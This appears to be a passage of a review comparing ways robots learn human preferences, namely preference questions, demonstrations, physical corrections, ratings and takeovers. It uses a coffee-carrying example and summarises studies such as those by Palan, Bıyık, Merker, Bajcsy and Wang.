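|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, choices only | 87% | 17% |
| Two tasks, choices and reasons | 98% | 71% |
| Four tasks, choices only | 87% | 53% |
| Four tasks, choices and reasons | 98% | 96% |

The model trained on choices alone scored 17% because it had mostly learned to prefer a colour. More varied tasks helped, and reasons helped further. People may not need to explain every choice. In a version without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the pairs reached 78% accuracy after the swap, compared with 54% for a model trained on that one task without reasons. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons, and the reasons were always correct. Hwang and colleagues note that reasons from people may be unreliable or costly to collect.

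Another way to separate two features is to let the person rearrange the scene. If a user drags the arm away from a laptop that stands next to a cup, the arm moves away from both, so the correction doesn't show which object the user had in mind. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, instead replay the same robot motion while the person moves the objects. If the person moves only the laptop, the correction cannot be about the cup.

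In Ngui and colleagues' experiment with a laptop and a cup, none of the models learned from robot motions alone that only the laptop mattered. With edits to the scene, one model, which was given measurements of how each object related to the robot's hand, learned something close to the truth. Two models that had to infer these relations marked too wide an area as bad. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have yet to study how ordinary users choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

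### A misjudged user and a changed mind

Even with the right features, the robot can be too confident if it overestimates how reliably the user answers. Suppose the user gives one answer in favour of avoiding the laptop and one in favour of avoiding the person. A robot that assumes 95% accuracy calculates a 90.25% probability that the user wants it to avoid both. If this user is right only 70% of the time, the correct figure is 49%, and the probability that the user wants it to avoid neither is 9% instead of 0.25%.

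Repeating questions also shows how reliable a person's answers are. Someone who is right 95% of the time repeats their answer in about nine cases out of ten, while someone who is right 70% of the time does so in about six. If the answers are less consistent than the robot assumed, it can lower its rationality coefficient and recalculate its belief from the answers it already has. It will then probably need to ask more questions, and it may find that this user needs easier ones.

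When a preference has changed, the robot predicts old answers well and recent ones badly. Suppose a user gave 20 answers showing that they didn't mind coffee near their old laptop, but they have since bought a new one and now do mind. If the robot weights all answers equally, it needs 20 contrary answers to get back to 50–50 on whether the user minds. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, it needs only six.

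Because it forgets old answers, the robot can never accumulate more evidence than ten fresh answers would give, so it has to keep asking about preferences that have not changed. It may take less effort to ask the user whether something has changed when recent predictions start to fail.

### Three checks before the robot moves

Before acting, the robot can test what it has learned by predicting answers it has not yet learned from. The questions it chose by information gain are a poor test, because it chose them for being hard to predict. The test also needs some questions whose answers the robot predicts with confidence.

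With the user who minds tilt, a robot that expects to predict 95% of answers correctly will get about 15 of 20 such questions right. If its model were correct, it would get 15 or fewer right in only about one in 390 tests. But 20 questions at 20 seconds each take the user nearly seven minutes. With only five questions, there is a 22% chance that the robot would predict every answer correctly and the test would miss the problem. The robot can learn from the answers after predicting them, so the time is not entirely wasted. Tien and colleagues' results suggest that some of the questions should come from new scenes and include the robot's own preferred behaviour.

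Showing the user the planned motion for approval tests the robot's behaviour directly. The user watches one trajectory, perhaps for ten seconds, and accepts or rejects it. The user can see the cup tilting even if the robot has no feature for tilt. Anyone who watched the feeding robot's planned motion take the spoon behind the patient's head would reject it, even though the reward model had passed its test on held-back pairs. Rejecting a plan before the motion starts also avoids having to halt a moving arm.

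However, approval covers one motion in one scene, and it shows that the user finds the motion acceptable, not that they like it best. If the robot also shows a good alternative, approval becomes a preference question, but the user then has more to watch. The user can also miss things, especially when watching on a screen.

Having software inspect the plan instead would save effort. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models' rankings of robot videos with those of human evaluators. The rankings matched on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would score 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, yet all three models gave high rewards. One of the models relied on GPT-5, so newer models may do better, but these results do not support leaving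 approval to software.

The remaining check costs the user nothing. The robot takes its planned trajectory and calculates, for every reward function it still considers plausible, how many points the user would lose compared with the best trajectory for them. Ellis and colleagues use the same difference in reward to describe the regret rule for choosing questions. After two answers from a user who is right 95% of the time, the losses are:

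| Planned trajectory | Both (90.25%) | Laptop only (4.75%) | Person only (4.75%) | Neither (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Around laptop | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Around person | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Around both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the robot ignores possibilities below 1%, the detour around both has a worst loss of 0.5, and every other trajectory has a worst loss of 1. If it includes "neither", all four trajectories have a worst loss of 1, so the check no longer gives a reason to choose one over another. The result depends on which possibilities count as plausible, which depends on the rationality coefficient. For the user who is right only 70% of the time, "neither" has a probability of 9%, so the robot should clearly include it.

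A designer could let the robot act if the worst loss is below some limit, and otherwise make it ask another question or leave the cup where it is. But the calculation covers only the reward functions on the robot's list. If none of them accounts for the cup's tilt, the robot can calculate a worst loss of zero for a path that spills the coffee.

### A driving test for the robot

In the checks so far, the robot predicts the user's choices or the user judges a plan. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), by Brown and colleagues, the person instead questions the robot, as in a driving test, to find out with as few questions as possible whether the robot's values match the person's.

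A few questions can be enough because some answers imply others. Suppose the user wants the coffee kept away from both the laptop and the person, and the robot's weights can take any value. The user first asks whether the robot prefers the detour around both to the detour around only the laptop. It does only if its person weight is above 0.5. The user then asks whether it prefers the detour around both to the detour around only the person, which requires a laptop weight above 0.5. If the robot says yes to both questions, the two weights add up to more than 1, so the user doesn't need to ask whether it also prefers the detour around both to the straight path.

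Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover an unlimited set of environments. In the coffee example, the two answers also settle what the robot will do on any other table where the same features and detour penalty apply, which is much more than approving a single plan can settle.

The argument holds only if the robot acts on the same reward function it used to answer, and if that function has the form the test assumes. A robot whose reward function leaves out tilt, or gives it a badly wrong weight, would still pass the coffee test because neither question mentions tilt. The test is short only because its designer knows which features matter.

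### Asking about things that have not happened

Some mistakes involve behaviour that nobody would want a real robot to try. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReQueST, a method that uses a learned model of the environment to generate behaviour for the user to rate before the robot acts. It looks for behaviour to which the current reward model gives a very high, very low or uncertain score, or which is not in that model's training data.

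The highly rated examples matter most for the problem that Tien and colleagues found. If the reward model gives a high score to moving a spoon behind the patient's head, ReQueST can show the user that motion and correct the score before the robot tries it on the patient. In the coffee example, it could show a simulated cup tipping over a simulated laptop. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, so they did not test how well people judge such scenes.

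Tian and colleagues give another reason to show bad behaviour. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because failures are expensive or dangerous to collect and researchers often filter them out. When Tian and colleagues gave one of their three reward models videos of real failures as examples, its judgements matched people's more closely and it made fewer serious errors in which it approved bad behaviour.

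A robot may also change its surroundings in ways the user doesn't want. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that changes only what the user has explicitly allowed. The agent asks for permission where the answer could most reduce its worst possible loss.

Suppose a notebook blocks the coffee robot's detour around both obstacles. For a user who cares about both, that route is worth 1 point, and the best route that leaves the notebook alone is worth 0.5. Moving the notebook could therefore gain half a point, so it may be worth asking permission. If moving a plant would only open a route worth 0.5, the robot can leave the plant alone without asking. This approach is easy for the user, who only has to say yes or no to a specific change, but a robot with many objects to avoid may have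 to take slow routes or give up more often.

Both methods depend on what the designer has represented. If the simulation treats coffee as a solid block, the user will never see it spill, however many tilted cups ReQueST shows. A robot that doesn't track marks on wood will not ask whether it may put a hot cup on the table. The user can also approve an action in advance and then dislike it when it happens, for example because the arm is noisy.

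## Questions compared with demonstrations

A demonstration is a choice among whole trajectories, so it can give the robot information about several features at once. If the coffee user chooses correctly about the laptop 95% of the time, and about the person equally often, one demonstration provides 1.427 bits, as much as two questions, one about each feature. With ten features, a good demonstration could replace many more questions. Bıyık and colleagues add that demonstrations convey the style and timing of a motion, while a question isolates one aspect of it.

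This advantage shrinks quickly if the demonstration is poor. A demonstrator who gets each feature right only 70% of the time provides 0.24 bits of information, a third of what one well-answered question provides. To provide more than that question, the demonstrator has to get each feature right at least 84% of the time.

### Arms that are hard to steer

Poor controls are one reason for poor demonstrations. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out that remote controls for robots are imprecise, and that many can command fewer kinds of movement than the arm can make. They also note that robots learn best from demonstrations in varied scenes, which take time and money to set up with real objects.

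Guiding the arm by hand is easier to learn than steering it with a virtual reality controller or a spacemouse, a desktop device that the user pushes and twists. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), participants practised with each method until they felt confident, and they needed less practice with hand guidance (p = 0.038).

Hand guidance can also be less work overall than remote control. *DexDirect* (2026) compared it with two remote-control systems on an adapted version of the NASA questionnaire. Hand guidance had an average workload score of 2.01, and the other two scored 3.08 and 3.81. Compared with the better remote-control system, hand guidance had lower scores for mental demand (1.77 versus 3.19) and frustration (1.47 versus 2.79), but participants had to move the arm themselves. The effort of giving a demonstration therefore depends heavily on the controls, and a study in which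 questions beat keyboard steering is little evidence of how they would compare with hand guidance.

### Habits that differ from wishes

Even skilled demonstrators may not act the way they want the robot to. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tend to want an autonomous car to drive more defensively than they drive themselves. A car that learned from their driving would be too aggressive for them, and more demonstrations would only reinforce the wrong style.

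The participants preferred the driving style they thought was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than that. If asked whether the car should drive like them, they would therefore probably have said yes, and a car that copied their driving would have been too aggressive for them. Showing them two drives and asking which is better avoids this problem, because they can judge the car's behaviour without knowing how they drive themselves. But their preferences also depended on the driving scenario, so a car would have to ask about several scenarios.

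### Five demonstrations, or one and fifteen questions

Palan and colleagues tested whether questions could make up for the weaknesses of demonstrations. They asked 15 people, six of whom had some experience in robotics, to teach a real Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person taught the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 preference questions. They gave the demonstrations by steering the arm's hand from a keyboard, after some time to get used to the controls. The researchers chose these amounts because, with a simulated teacher, they led both methods to learn the reward function about equally well.

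The robot then trained in simulation with each learned reward function and performed three trajectories for the participant on the real arm. The test scenes differed from the training scene, so the robot could not succeed just by copying what it had seen.

Participants judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed method and said they would rather use that method in future (p = 0.0201 for both), but they did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297). Many had trouble steering the arm, which should have made giving five demonstrations seem harder. But several also disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each question, and one found the questions tricky to understand.

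With demonstrations alone, the robot often did not try to reach the target. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test scene the block was closer to the robot than it had been in training. The learned reward function then penalized going near the block more than it rewarded reaching the target. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training scenes would fix this. The mixed method had this problem much less, and they suggest that questions may be more robust to such flaws, but they did not test this rigorously.

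The study is good evidence that one demonstration and some questions can beat five demonstrations given by keyboard. It doesn't show that questions work better alone, since both methods included a demonstration. Using a simulated teacher to match the amounts may also have favoured the mixed method, because real people steer worse than the simulated teacher did. But the robot was slow to compose its questions and chose them by volume removal, so faster and easier questions might have changed the result on ease.

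### Why the demonstration should come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot learns at least as much if it collects demonstrations before asking questions as it would in the reverse order. In either order, the total can be split in the same way:

total information = information from the demonstration + information the answers add to it

The first term is the same in both orders, because the person gives the same demonstration no matter when the robot asks for it. Only the second term can differ. A robot that has already seen the demonstration can ask the same questions as one that hasn't, or pick better ones, so it has no reason to do worse.

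For example, suppose the coffee user's demonstration will be 95% accurate about the laptop but will ignore the person, and the robot knows this. If the demonstration comes first, the robot then asks about the person and gains a total of 1.427 bits. If the question comes first, the robot has no reason to prefer one obstacle over the other and may ask about the laptop. The demonstration then mostly repeats the answer, and the total is 0.880 bits.

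The proof depends on three assumptions that may not hold in practice. One is that questions do not affect the demonstration. If a question about the person at the table reminded the user to steer around them, asking before the demonstration might be better. Another is that the robot has the right model of how people demonstrate. If it wrongly assumes that the user attended to every feature, it will choose its questions from a distorted belief.

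The third is that the robot picks the best possible series of questions after the demonstration. The robots in these experiments pick only the best next question, which guarantees the result for one question but not for several.

They also tested the order on four simulated tasks, with 100 random users each. Every user answered 15 questions, and the robot received one demonstration before the questions, after them, or not at all. The demonstration was the best ready-made trajectory for that user. Putting it first was consistently but only slightly better than putting it last. Leaving it out was much worse, especially when the robot had asked few questions. For a designer, getting one good demonstration therefore matters more than when the robot receives it.

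### How many questions a demonstration saves

In another set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave the robot zero, one or three demonstrations before it asked any questions. They measured how many questions it needed, without a demonstration, to learn as much as it did from one demonstration and ten questions.

| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration | Questions saved | Three demonstrations instead of one |
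|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | 20 | faster for the first ten questions only |
| Lunar lander | 35 | 25 | faster |
| Fetch arm, reaching | 20 | 10 | slower, but still faster than none |

At 20 seconds per question, the demonstration would save the user between three and eight minutes of watching. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only eight times. They also chose the questions by volume removal, and a better rule might have needed fewer questions, in which case the demonstration would save less time.

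Bıyık and colleagues attribute the result on the Fetch arm to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are much harder to produce for an arm with many joints. A planning program that knew the true reward function generated all the demonstrations in these simulations, and even it could apparently produce poor ones. People steering a real arm might do worse.

More demonstrations can do harm because the robot becomes more confident with each one, even if they all contain the same mistake. In the earlier example, one demonstration that neglected the person at the table lowered the robot's estimate of the probability that the user cares about that person from 50% to 12%. Three such demonstrations would lower it to 0.25%. After one demonstration, a single answer in favour of avoiding the person would bring the estimate back to 50%, but after three the user would have to give three such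 answers.

Palan and colleagues got more out of a demonstration by using it as one of the options in the questions. The user ranks it against two new trajectories, and the favourite replaces it in the next question. This ensures that at least one option is reasonably close to what the user wants. In simulations that started from a poor demonstration, the robot learned as much from ten of these questions as it did from about 20 ordinary ones on the lunar lander task and well over 25 on Driver. The benefit was smaller with a good demonstration. However, the user has to watch three trajectories per question, and some of the benefit may come from ranking three options instead of choosing between two.

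### Finding what the demonstrator neglected

If a robot knew which features the demonstrator had neglected, it could ask about those and trust the demonstration on the rest. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A demonstrator who is thinking about the robot's distance from a laptop will keep it similar each time, while distances they aren't thinking about will vary more.

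Suppose that in five demonstrations, the cup passes 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 centimetres from the laptop, and 15, 42, 28, 60 and 35 centimetres from the person. The robot calculates each variance by adding up the squared differences from the average and dividing by four, one less than the number of demonstrations. This gives 0.5 for the laptop and 279.5 for the person.

What counts as a large variance depends on the feature. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when they ignore it. The robot then compares all the possible sets of neglected features:

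P(set | variances) is proportional to P(set) × product of P(variance of each feature | neglected or attended to)

If demonstrators who ignore the person are 20 times as likely to produce a variance of 279.5 as those who don't, then observing that variance raises the probability that the user ignored the person from 50% to 95%.

The distance from an apple on the table would also vary a lot, because people don't usually care about it. To avoid pointless questions, the robot first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to pick the features that a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This keeps the list short, but a user with an unusual wish, such as keeping coffee away from the apple, might never get to express it.

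High variance in a feature is also an imperfect sign that the user neglected it. The feature may vary because the user is indifferent to it, so the robot still has to ask. More seriously, a user who never thinks about the person may take the same short path past them every time. The variance would then be low, and the robot could mistake a habit for a deliberate choice.

### Asking for a better demonstration

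Once the robot has found a neglected feature, it can name the feature and ask for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns about that feature mainly from the new demonstrations and about everything else mainly from the old ones. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, the robot learned faster this way than by asking for demonstrations of randomly chosen features.

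Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people who guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. They told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Before the new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the feature it was unsure about. An experimenter read the requests aloud. In each of these three conditions, every participant gave three demonstrations for each of two features.

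| Guidance | Change in reward | Workload (out of 100) | Length of a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 s |
| Robot performs the task | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 s |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 s |

The reward scale runs from 0 to 1 across the range of test trajectories, so naming the feature improved the robot's behaviour by about 2% of that range. The other two kinds of guidance made it slightly worse. The differences from naming the feature were significant (p < .001), but the differences in workload and duration were not.

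Most of the improvement seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all features equally for the demonstrations in the third row, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other rows. When they used the special weighting for all three kinds of guidance, the three no longer differed significantly. But a robot can use this weighting with confidence only if it knows what the person was attending to, and naming the feature is one way to achieve this. Participants who only watched the robot perform the task often guessed wrong about what it had failed to learn.

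The robot's request was ambiguous. When it said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the mug as far away as possible, while others moved it closer than before to show a safe working distance. These demonstrations gave the robot conflicting information. Five participants preferred hearing the feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

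### Asking a question instead

In their later study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues argue that asking for another demonstration puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to convey the feature. Their robot first corrects the belief it formed from the demonstrations, then asks preference questions instead of requesting another demonstration.

The correction matters because a mistaken belief also affects which questions the robot asks. After three demonstrations that neglect the person, the coffee robot expects to gain only 0.005 bits from asking about the person, so it has almost no reason to ask. If it knew about the neglect, it could reset the probability to 50%. Asking would then be worth 0.47 bits, and one answer in favour of avoiding the person would raise the probability to 88%.

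Real weights can take any value, so Merker and colleagues summarise the belief about each weight as a bell curve. They keep the curves for features that the demonstrator attended to. For neglected features, they replace the curve with a flat line, which treats all values as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, they use a narrow curve centred on zero, and make it narrower if the language model is more confident that the feature is irrelevant. A robot that chooses questions by information gain will then ask about the neglected features, because most of the uncertainty is there.

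The robot also names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it when comparing the trajectories. It then treats the answer as evidence about that feature only.

In simulations of two tasks, the corrected belief improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the ordinary method. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. If the diagnosis wrongly labelled a feature as neglected, the robot discarded something it had already learned and performed worse at first. The cue helped early on, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance later declined. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others.

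Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task with and without the corrected belief, and with and without the cue. They gave ten answers for each of two neglected features in each of the four conditions. Both the correction and the cue improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped about as much as the other, and together they helped most. The cue also made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced workload (p = 0.002), while the correction had no effect on workload:

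| Workload (out of 100) | No cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Corrected belief | 25.1 | 17.2 |

Not everyone liked the cue. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features. The rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly.

These results show what the method can do when the diagnosis is right, because the researchers told the robot exactly which feature it had neglected. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated demonstrator. In both MIT studies, participants worked towards goals that the researchers had given them, so neither study tested whether a robot could discover somebody's own preferences. Neither study compared how much a robot learns from new demonstrations and from questions.

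### Which is more work?

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of the two remedies, questions with a cue (from their later study) and demonstrations with a named feature (from the earlier one).

| Workload (out of 100) | Questions | Demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| All six scales | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| All except physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

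(The earlier study's 25.6 for these demonstrations is an estimate from a statistical model.)

The difference in physical demand is large and accounts for about two thirds of the difference in overall workload. For someone with weak arms or a painful shoulder, it could be reason enough to choose one method over the other.

There is no good evidence that the other kinds of effort differed, but they may not be equal. A 95% confidence interval for the last row, calculated from the reported figures, runs from about 9 points more work for questions to about 15 points less. Twelve people per group are too few for a more precise estimate. Each group also had different people in it, so differences between them could have affected the scores. Those who answered questions were younger, with an average age of 23.8 compared with 28.5.

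Without the cue, questions scored 24.7 and 25.1 for overall workload, slightly more than the 24.2 for demonstrations. Questions still require almost no physical effort, so people may find them more demanding in other ways without the cue. Replacing demonstrations with questions may therefore not reduce the total workload unless the robot also tells people what to look for.

The two groups also did different amounts of teaching before filling in the questionnaire: one answered 20 questions and the other gave six demonstrations. At 16.6 seconds each, six demonstrations take about 100 seconds of guiding the arm. If each pair of trajectories took ten seconds to play side by side, 20 questions would take at least 200 seconds. The researchers did not report answering times or match the amounts of teaching by how much the robot learned, so the scores do not show which method takes less effort to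 reach the same result.

The setting also favoured questions, because participants answered them in simulation, whereas demonstrators used a real arm. Comparing motions on a real arm would add little physical effort, but it could add time and mental effort. Demonstrations also had an advantage, because participants guided the arm by hand. Questions might have compared better against keyboard steering, which many people in the Fetch study found difficult.

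## Questions compared with corrections and ratings given while the robot moves

A person who demonstrates a task has to guide the arm through all of it, including the parts the robot already does well. With live feedback, the robot does the task and the person reacts to its mistakes by pushing the arm, rating its behaviour, or temporarily taking over the controls. This can save a lot of work, but the robot has to start moving before it has learned what the person wants.

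### How a push changes the weights

A push moves the arm at one point on its path, so the robot first has to guess the whole trajectory that the person had in mind. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, do this by bending the planned trajectory. The pushed point moves furthest and drags the neighbouring points with it, while the start and end stay where they are. The robot assumes that the person prefers the bent trajectory to the planned one, and shifts its weights towards the features of the bent one:

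new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent trajectory − features of planned trajectory)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much one push can change the weights. If the bent trajectory passes farther from the laptop, the laptop weight goes up. The robot then plans the rest of its motion with the new weights and repeats the calculation for as long as the person keeps pushing.

To react this quickly, the robot keeps only its most likely set of weights instead of a full belief. It therefore has no measure of its uncertainty and cannot calculate which question would be worth asking.

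### One push at the coffee table

Suppose the user wants the cup kept away from both the laptop and the person. The robot's current weights are 0.7 for the person and 0 for the laptop. A detour still takes half a point off the score, so the robot goes around the person but not the laptop. Clearance can now take any value from 0 to 1, so a push can change it gradually.

The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, and by accident also swings the cup closer to the person. With α = 1, the weights change as follows:

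| Feature | Planned | Bent | Old weight | New weight, updating both | New weight, updating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop clearance | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Person clearance | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the robot updates its weights for both the laptop and the person, it starts to avoid the laptop but stops going around the person. The user then has to push again to restore the weight for the person, which was correct before the first push. Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by updating only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. The robot then goes around both obstacles. But if the accidental change had been larger than the intended one, the robot would have updated only the wrong weight.

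In simulations, a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps if it updated every weight, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time. The results with 12 real people were less clear. When the robot had both the angle of the cup and its height wrong, it learned more accurate weights by updating one at a time. When only the height was wrong, this method kept the angle closer to correct but learned the height less well. Participants felt they had fewer mistakes to undo, but they did not push for significantly less time or with significantly less force.

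Both versions also treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot learn from a whole series of pushes, which helps when a single push can't easily show what the person wants. In its example, a user wants robot arms to carry a bag past some cabinets without squashing the bag.

### Less pushing, but no more predictable

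Ten people tested Bajcsy and colleagues' method on a real arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, lifted it too high or took it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it by pushing it during a 15-second motion. For comparison, they also used an ordinary compliant arm, which does not learn from pushes. With the learning arm, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got closer to the motion they were aiming for (p < 0.0001 for each).

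| Rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Ordinary arm | Arm that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in predictability was not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". People who push the arm find out what the robot has learned only when it moves in a new direction, whereas a preference question shows them both trajectories before the robot adopts either.

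The study compares learning from pushes with ignoring them, so it does not show whether pushing is easier than answering questions. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the desired motion in advance. At home, a user would also have to notice that something was wrong and decide whether it was worth correcting.

### When people correct a robot

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied that decision. Sixty people each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the matching hole. They could push the arm whenever they wanted. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan. Without help, the plan would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half.

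| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful trials that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path still to travel at the first correction | 4.6% | 14.2% |

(The last row is for robots that took the most direct path.)

People corrected the competent robot earlier and more readily than the weak one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and leave more of its mistakes uncorrected. They suggest that participants held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt. At these rates, somebody supervising the competent robot would correct about 20 of the 64 trials, about five of them unnecessarily.

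Some of the robots moved legibly, exaggerating the start of each motion to make the destination obvious. This had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to step in, although the researchers had expected it to help. With only ten people in each combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

People generally waited to push the arm until it had nearly arrived. A late push could still fix the mistake in this task because the mistake was at the end of the path. If the arm were carrying a cup over a laptop halfway across the table, people would need to push it much earlier.

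The results also matter for a robot that treats the absence of a correction as approval. Wang and colleagues advise more caution about this when the robot is competent, because they calculate that 7.1% of uncorrected trials were planned failures for the competent robot and 4.1% for the weak one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rate of missed corrections. 48 of the weak robot's 64 trials were planned failures. If people missed 11.3% of those, five or six of the roughly 21 uncorrected trials were failures, or about 26%. The same calculation gives 1% for the competent robot. The absence of a correction would then be a less reliable sign of approval with the weak robot, which has more to learn.

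Nor can a robot infer much from how hard somebody pushes. More effort went with more precise corrections, but the relationship was weak.

### One correction as many comparisons

A correction resembles an answer to a preference question, because the person rejects one motion in favour of another. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use this resemblance to get many comparisons from a single push. They worked with 876 corrections from the shape-sorting data, all from the first 90% of the planned motion. (They give the number of participants as 120, although the original study reports 60.)

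For the motion after the push, the method divides the corrected path and the robot's planned path into 30 matching moments and assumes that the person prefers the corrected version of each. For the motion before it, the method assumes that the robot's behaviour kept getting worse until the person stepped in, so each moment was better than the one after it. A neural network learns from these comparisons how good each moment of a motion is.

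The researchers first tested whether the network could infer where the person wanted the shape to go. They measured the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the right answer, where 0 is a perfect match. The mismatch was 0.07 with the 30 comparisons after the push, 0.16 with the comparisons before it, and 0.70 with a single comparison between the two whole paths. The comparisons before the push were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. Combining the comparisons from before and after the push worked well on both tests, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

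This method gives the robot the kind of data that preference questions provide, without asking the person anything. But it has to guess most of the comparisons, because the person never made them. It assumes that the arm's behaviour steadily got worse before the correction, when the arm may have been doing well until it turned towards the wrong hole. However, a version that allowed for behaviour improving before it got worse performed less well on both tests. Training also relied on knowing the right hole for every correction, which a robot in a home would not know. Wang and Fitzgerald tested the method only on recordings, and leave open whether it would reduce the number of corrections that a working robot needs.

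### Ratings that arrive late

Pressing a button to rate behaviour as good or bad takes less effort than pushing the robot's arm to correct it, and the person can do it from across the room. The best-known method for learning from such ratings is TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A TAMER robot learns to predict what rating the person would give each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

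The robot has to allow for the time people take to react. Suppose the coffee arm passes over the laptop and the user presses "bad" half a second later, when the arm is already moving away. A robot that applies the rating to its current action learns that moving away from laptops is bad. TAMER instead spreads the rating over recent actions, according to how likely each was to have prompted it. If the arm chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds, TAMER might assign 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% of the rating to the last four actions, starting with the most recent. Most of the rating then goes to what the arm did over the laptop, although some still goes to the wrong actions.

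A preference question avoids this problem because the person judges each whole trajectory after watching it. The robot could also ask for a rating at the end of a trajectory. A good-or-bad rating carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between two trajectories. The person has to watch only one trajectory to give a rating, but its meaning is less clear than that of a choice.

### Praise that depends on current behaviour

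Suppose the coffee robot has always carried the cup straight over the laptop, and one day it passes 20 centimetres to the side. The user presses "good". A week later the robot usually keeps 30 centimetres away, and when it passes at 20 again, the user presses "bad". The user's preferences have not changed, but a TAMER robot gets contradictory ratings for the same action. It may learn that the action is mediocre, or go back to an older behaviour.

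MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people's praise and criticism depend on how the learner currently behaves. Their method, COACH, treats a rating as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the robot's usual behaviour. In the example, if a pass at 20 centimetres is worth 0.6 points to the user, the correct rating is +0.2 when the robot's usual pass is worth 0.4 and −0.1 when it is worth 0.7.

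COACH makes an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the rating. No rating means no change, so as the robot improves, the user can stop praising behaviour that has become normal without the robot unlearning it.

COACH still relies on an assumption about what the user is comparing the action with. A user who has just watched a different robot, or who has forgotten how this one behaved last week, may be using a different standard. In a preference question, the user compares each trajectory with the other one on the screen. A bad rating also doesn't show what the robot should do instead, whereas a push at least shows a direction.

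### Taking over the controls

When a nudge isn't enough, a person can take over and show the robot how to recover. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the robot acts on its own. When the person sees it getting into trouble, they take control, steer it back to safety and hand control back. The robot adds only these recoveries to its training data, then retrains to imitate them. It copies actions and doesn't learn a reward function, so it gets no general rule about laptops that it could apply on another table.

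Takeovers address a weakness of ordinary demonstrations. A skilled driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so a car trained on that driving has no examples of how to get back. An earlier method, DAgger, collected such examples by switching control between person and robot at random. Kelly and colleagues argue that this switching makes people steer badly, because the car responds inconsistently to their steering.

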